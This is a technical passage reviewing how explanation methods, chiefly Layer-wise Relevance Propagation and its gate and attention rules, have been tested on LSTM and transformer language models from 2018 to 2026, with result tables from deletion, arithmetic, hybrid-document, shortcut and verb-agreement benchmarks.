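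A handful of heatmaps is thin evidence, and a strange one can be the fault of the network or of the explanation. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, therefore built short phrases for the same network and averaged the scores. They took the 50 words that the network rated most clearly positive and the 50 it rated most clearly negative. They combined these with negations and amplifiers (words like "very") that the network classified as neutral on their own. They then kept only phrases on which the network had reacted to the added word in the expected way, and used the predicted class as the target class:

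| Example | Target class | Average word scores | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | negative | not 2.5, good −1.4 | 213 |
| very good | very positive | very 1.1, good 4.5 | 347 |
| very bad | very negative | very 0.8, bad 4.3 | 173 |
| not very good | negative | not 2.7, very −0.3, good −2.0 | 1,745 |

The words in the first column are placeholders. The 2.5 in "not good" came from phrases with the negations "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor", so many of the phrases were not normal English.

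In "not good", the negation counts toward the negative class and "good" counts against it. Since the network rates the negation as neutral by itself, the score of 2.5 must come from the combination of the two words. An amplifier has the same sign as the word it strengthens but a much smaller score. As one would hope, "very" in "not very good" counts slightly against the negative class, like "good".

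These averages cover only the negations the network handled more reliably, so they don't show how often it failed. Before the researchers dropped the less reliable ones, the network classified 60% of the negated positive phrases as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as still positive. It failed on almost all the negated negative phrases, classifying only 1% as neutral and the rest as negative or very negative. Arras and colleagues think this is probably because such phrases are rarer in the training data, and in language generally. The 2017 heatmaps are compatible with these failures, because a "not" can slightly lower the score for "very negative" without changing the predicted class.

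### Two misread sentences

The network classified "It never fails to engage us", which is high praise, as very negative. In the 2017 heatmap, which explained the true class, "fails" had strongly negative relevance. In 2019 Arras and colleagues instead explained the predicted class, which they recommend for understanding single decisions. They also wrote some variants of the sentence by hand. The network rated "engages us" as positive and "never engages us" as negative, so it could use "never", but it apparently did not do so in the full sentence. The researchers suspect that the effect of "fails" was so strong that it overwhelmed that of "never".

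That may be right, but the phrase experiment suggests a broader explanation. "Never fails" is a negated negative, a construction this network almost never got right, so the problem might be with the whole type of phrase and have little to do with "fails" in particular. Replacing "fails" with weaker negative verbs would have helped separate the two explanations.

The other sentence is "ecks this one off your must-see list", where "ecks" is a pun on crossing something out. The network classified it as very positive, but its true class is very negative. With the true class as the target, "must-see" had negative relevance, so LRP at least locates the word behind the mistake. The researchers again tried variants. The network correctly classified "a must-see film" as very positive and took the negation into account in "neither a must-see film", but it still classified "never a must-see film" as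 very positive, even though "never" had reversed "engages us".

Both sentences suggest that one strongly charged word can override the words around it, and the variants make this more convincing than the heatmaps alone would. But Arras and colleagues chose the two sentences and wrote the variants themselves, and the network puts more than half of the test sentences in the wrong class. They warned in 2017 that an explanation can only be as good as the network it explains. We can't tell from these examples how often this network makes such mistakes, or whether a better LSTM would make them.

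## 2018–2026: tests of the word scores, from LSTMs to transformers

When a heatmap looks odd, either the explanation or the network may be at fault. Arras and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that real texts have no known correct relevances to check the heatmap against. They therefore gave LSTMs a task so simple that the right relevances are obvious, and used it to compare LRP with other methods and the signal-take-all rule with other rules for gates.

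### Other rules and other methods

The signal-take-all rule gives the gate no relevance, but three rival rules give it a share. The proportional rule divides the relevance according to the values of the gate and the signal, as though the network had added them:

R_gate = gate / (gate + signal) · R_product

R_signal = signal / (gate + signal) · R_product

The absolute rule does the same after removing the minus signs, and the equal split gives each factor half. Arras and colleagues trace the proportional rule to work by Ding and colleagues on machine translation and the equal split to work by Arjona-Medina and colleagues on reinforcement learning.

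Take a gate of 0.8 and a signal of −0.5, whose product of −0.4 has a relevance of −0.4:

| Rule | Gate's relevance | Signal's relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | −0.40 |
| Proportional | −1.07 | 0.67 |
| Absolute | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Equal split | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Each row adds up to −0.4, so conservation doesn't distinguish the rules. The proportional rule looks the worst here, because it gives positive relevance to a signal that lowered the cell's value. Any relevance the gate receives then passes back through the gate's weights to the current word and the network's earlier outputs.

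Occlusion and contextual decomposition are rival methods that work without relevance rules. Occlusion sets one word's embedding to zero, runs the network again, and takes the drop in the class's score or probability as the word's relevance. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues published in 2018, runs the LSTM forward while keeping two totals, one for the chosen word and one for the rest of the text. To keep them apart, it has to approximate the activation functions with linear ones. Both methods need a new run for every word, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass for the whole text.

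### Adding and subtracting

In the arithmetic test, every step of the input has two slots. At most steps, the first slot holds zero and the second holds a random number that the network should ignore. At two randomly chosen steps, the first slot holds the random number and the second holds zero. The network has to add these two first-slot numbers or subtract the later from the earlier, depending on the task. Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single memory cell, and explained their outputs on 2,500 test sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The networks made almost no errors, so any odd relevance scores had to come from the explanation.

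A good method should give each of the two numbers a relevance that varies in step with the number itself. For addition, both correlations should be near +100%. For subtraction, they should be near +100% for the first number and −100% for the second. The last column gives the share of all relevance, ignoring signs, that fell on the two numbers in the subtraction task:

| Method | Addition, first and second number (%) | Subtraction, first and second number (%) | Share on the two numbers (%) |
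|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 100.0 and 100.0 | 98.5 and −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient × Input | 100.0 and 100.0 | 97.9 and −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 and 100.0 | 99.0 and −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 and 100.0 | −25.9 and −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, equal split | 29.0 and 51.5 | 7.7 and −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, absolute | 7.0 and 12.4 | 1.2 and −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 and 10.1 | 3.1 and −8.4 | 15.0 |

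Subtraction is harder than addition because order matters. A network that adds can sum whatever appears in the first slot, but one that subtracts has to use its gates to keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues think occlusion failed because the networks were trained only on inputs with two numbers and made errors when one was missing. Contextual decomposition probably failed because gates close to 0 or 1 are hard to approximate with a linear function.

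The three rival gate rules failed even on addition, which is strong evidence against using them on standard LSTMs. LRP and Gradient × Input both passed, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. The test also suits the signal-take-all rule rather well, because it avoids the kind of input on which that rule is known to fail. Earlier versions of the task had explicit markers for the numbers the network should use, and these played much the same role as the money bag in the coin game. Arras and colleagues left them out because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get. They call the test necessary but not sufficient.

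### Deleting words from film reviews

The same study repeated the word-deletion test on the sentiment LSTM from 2017, this time including competing methods that also give signed scores. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words per sentence and rescaled the changes in accuracy so that random deletion is 0 and occlusion by probability is 100. Occlusion is a natural upper reference point because it works in nearly the same way as the test, by removing words and observing the output.

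| Method | Highest scores first, correctly classified | Lowest scores first, misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion by probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion by score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × Input | 66 | 31 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

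Gradient × Input nearly matches LRP on convolutional networks like the one for newsgroup posts. The two methods differ in an LSTM because of its gates and tanh functions, and there LRP is clearly better at finding the words the network relies on.

LRP does much less well at finding words that count against the true class. Occlusion by probability probably does better because it also takes into account words that raise a rival class's score, while LRP explained only one class's score.

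### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

In 2018, Poerner and colleagues in Munich, who had no part in developing LRP, published the first broad comparison of explanation methods for text. Their two tests don't require deleting words or using human judges.

For the first test they shuffled sentences from many newsgroup posts or restaurant and shop reviews, joined them ten at a time, and had a network classify the resulting hybrid documents. If the network answers "medicine", the word with the highest score for medicine should come from a medical post. The second test uses sentences from Wikipedia, cut off just before the verb, and a network that predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. The highest-scoring word should be the verb's subject, which may be a long way back. These are the hit rates for the LSTMs:

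| Method | Newsgroup hybrids | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| LRP | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Occlusion of single words | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Random choice | 0.22 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' own method, runs the network on thousands of short snippets of the text and fits a simple linear model to the results. It scored best overall on the hybrid test but did badly on verb agreement, because a snippet of at most six words often can't contain both the subject and the place where the verb belongs. Always picking the last word before the verb would have scored 0.66 on verb agreement. DeepLIFT, which is closely related to LRP, explains how the score differs from that of a blank input. Poerner and colleagues found LRP and DeepLIFT the most consistent across all their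 tests and five network designs, and they used the signal-take-all approach to gates for both.

Their answer keys are imperfect. A favourable review can contain an unfavourable sentence, and in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a good clue to the plural even though the subject is "events". Such errors lower the hit rates of all methods, so they matter less for the ranking. The results agree well with those of Arras and colleagues and would be hard to attribute to one group's test design.

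### Broken sentences and planted words

Poerner and colleagues also objected to the word-deletion test. A text with words missing is often ungrammatical and unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may change because the text is damaged rather than because a particular word is gone. Arras and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their sentences might be partly broken, but replied that closing the gap after deleting a word gives more natural text than setting its embedding to zero, and that both methods gave similar results.

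That reply doesn't remove the problem, since both ways produce unfamiliar input. Occlusion failed on the subtraction task, apparently for the same reason. Deletion curves are still useful for comparing methods, but they are more convincing when a test on intact texts agrees with them, as the verb-agreement test does for LSTMs.

Another way around the problem is to plant words that determine the label. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by adding artificial words to copies of some training texts. In the simplest version, one planted word determines the label. In the harder versions, the label depends on two planted words appearing together, or on their order. Models trained on these texts classified texts with planted words almost perfectly, while models trained without planted words classified only 50% correctly. The first group must therefore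 have relied on the planted words, and a good method should rank those words first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a reader's own marking of important words can't show with the same certainty which words the model relied on.

Bastings and colleagues tested gradients, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank input) and LIME, but not LRP. The best method depended on the model. On LSTMs, Gradient × Input always ranked a single planted word first, but its precision fell to between 0.35 and 0.76 when a second word had to be present. On BERT, a transformer, its precision was only 0.29 to 0.59 across all versions. The length of the gradient worked better on BERT, with precision of 0.99 or more in seven of nine tests, than on the LSTM, where it was only about 0.5 in six of nine.

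Gradient length ranks words in the same order as sensitivity analysis, so the method that did badly in every LSTM test above was the best of the four on BERT. A method's success on LSTMs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on transformers, so LRP needed new tests there.

### From gates to attention

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, process a text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their central operation is attention. For each token, the model computes a weight for every token it can draw on, and then forms a weighted sum:

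output = A₁ · V₁ + A₂ · V₂ + … + A_N · V_N

The values V₁ to V_N are lists of numbers computed from the tokens. The weights A₁ to A_N are positive and add up to 1. The model gets them by comparing the tokens with each other and passing the results through the softmax function. Each term is a weight times a value, which raises the same question as the gate and the signal in an LSTM, namely how to divide the score between the two factors.

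Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, found that earlier explanation methods could badly violate conservation on transformers. They address this by treating part of the forward computation, including the attention weights, as constant when propagating relevance backward. With the attention weights held constant, the values get all the relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that this is the signal-take-all rule again.

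Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this leaves the softmax unexplained. A token can matter because it directs attention elsewhere, and constant weights hide that. AttnLRP instead uses the equal split, so half of the relevance goes to the attention weights. It then needs a rule for the softmax:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ · ΣR′)

Here xᵢ is a raw comparison result, sᵢ is its softmax weight, R′ᵢ is the relevance of that weight, and ΣR′ is the total relevance of all the weights. Suppose two raw results are 1 and 0, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, with relevances of 0.5 and 0.1. The first raw result then gets 0.5 − 0.73 · 0.6, or about 0.06, and the second gets 0, so most of the 0.6 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because a softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, and they treat that output like a bias.

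The equal split did badly on standard LSTMs but works better in transformers, probably because of the LSTM's forget gate. Under the equal split, that gate takes half of the memory's relevance at each backward step, so less than a thousandth remains on this route after ten steps. A transformer connects distant tokens directly, and it adds each attention layer's input to its output, so relevance can also bypass the multiplication. The number of halvings therefore depends on the number of layers rather than the length of the text.

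Another weakness of the equal split is that the explanation depends on the order of multiplication, even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If a network computes (2 · 3) · 4, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 · (3 · 4), they are 12, 6 and 6. For two small image classifiers that differed only in this order, the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was 0.79, when it should have been 1.

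You and colleagues also compared both LRP variants with leave-one-out scores, a form of occlusion, on BERT. For short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 with constant attention weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. For longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. But leave-one-out is a doubtful basis for judging LRP, because when they deleted tokens in order of their scores, both LRP variants separated important from unimportant tokens better than leave-one-out did, by a wide margin on the long reviews. The two variants performed similarly in this test, with AttnLRP slightly better on the short sentences and slightly worse on the long reviews.

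### Verb agreement in language models

In 2025, Arras and colleagues tested verb agreement again, using about 29,000 natural sentences and six language models. They explained the difference between a model's scores for the two forms of the verb, such as "is" and "are", which leaves out whatever supports both forms equally. An explanation counted as a hit if one of its two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. They included only sentences where the model had chosen the right form.

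| Model | AttnLRP | LRP, constant attention | ALTI-Logit | Length of the gradient | Gradient × Input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.775 | 0.688 | | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | 0.641 | 0.560 | | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT2-small | 0.705 | 0.738 | 0.867 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.779 | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
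| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.885 | 0.747 | 0.614 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit also divides the model's score and treats attention weights as constants, but it does not trace relevance back through the layers between the attention layers. Arras and colleagues did not adapt it to BERT.

AttnLRP is clearly best on the Llama models, and ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2, where even the older LRP variant beats AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain this difference, since the models have largely similar components. Gradients do well on BERT, as they did with the planted words, but are barely better than chance on Llama. Testing only one family of models would have led to the wrong general conclusion.

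The benchmark provides little evidence about whether the signs of the scores are right. Under one of its measures, the subject should get positive relevance and every other word zero or negative relevance, and both LRP variants did worse than random scores on all six models. Arras and colleagues attribute this to the measure, which seems right, because other words can properly support the verb form too. This leaves the signs on transformers without a good test, although signed scores were one of LRP's main advantages in the earlier work.

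The results also depend on which word the benchmark counts as correct. An earlier benchmark had used the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. With the right subjects, ALTI-Logit's result on GPT2-small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81 on a measure based on how high the subject ranks.

### LRP in language models since 2025

Researchers are still changing the rules of LRP. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) noticed that existing variants ignore position. A transformer has no built-in representation of word order, so it needs extra numbers that encode each token's position. If a model adds 0.2 for the position to 0.6 from the token's embedding, a quarter of the relevance there belongs to the position. Earlier variants dropped that part, which violates conservation. Bakish and colleagues add rules to recover it and report significantly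 better results than AttnLRP on text and images. However, their final score for a token adds up only the positive parts, so it can no longer show that a word counted against the output.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested AttnLRP on real failures of language models in following instructions, mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on track, then used AttnLRP to explain why the model preferred the wrong token. They found a clean pair for 41% of the failures in mathematics, but for only 17% to 21% in the other areas. Even for these pairs, the relevances were only sometimes informative. All the models had fewer than eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026.

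Deletion remains a standard test despite the objection to it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes a two-sided version for models with up to 32 billion parameters. Removing the highest-scoring tokens should make the model's answer much less probable, and keeping only those tokens should preserve the answer.

Because no rule performs best everywhere, one practical option is to choose the rules separately for each model. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) does this for three models of gene activity in cells, two of them built on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. The researchers ranked genes by relevance in one set of cells, masked them in that order in different cells, and kept the combination of LRP rules that did best on each model. Their choice of rules still depends on how the models react to incomplete input.
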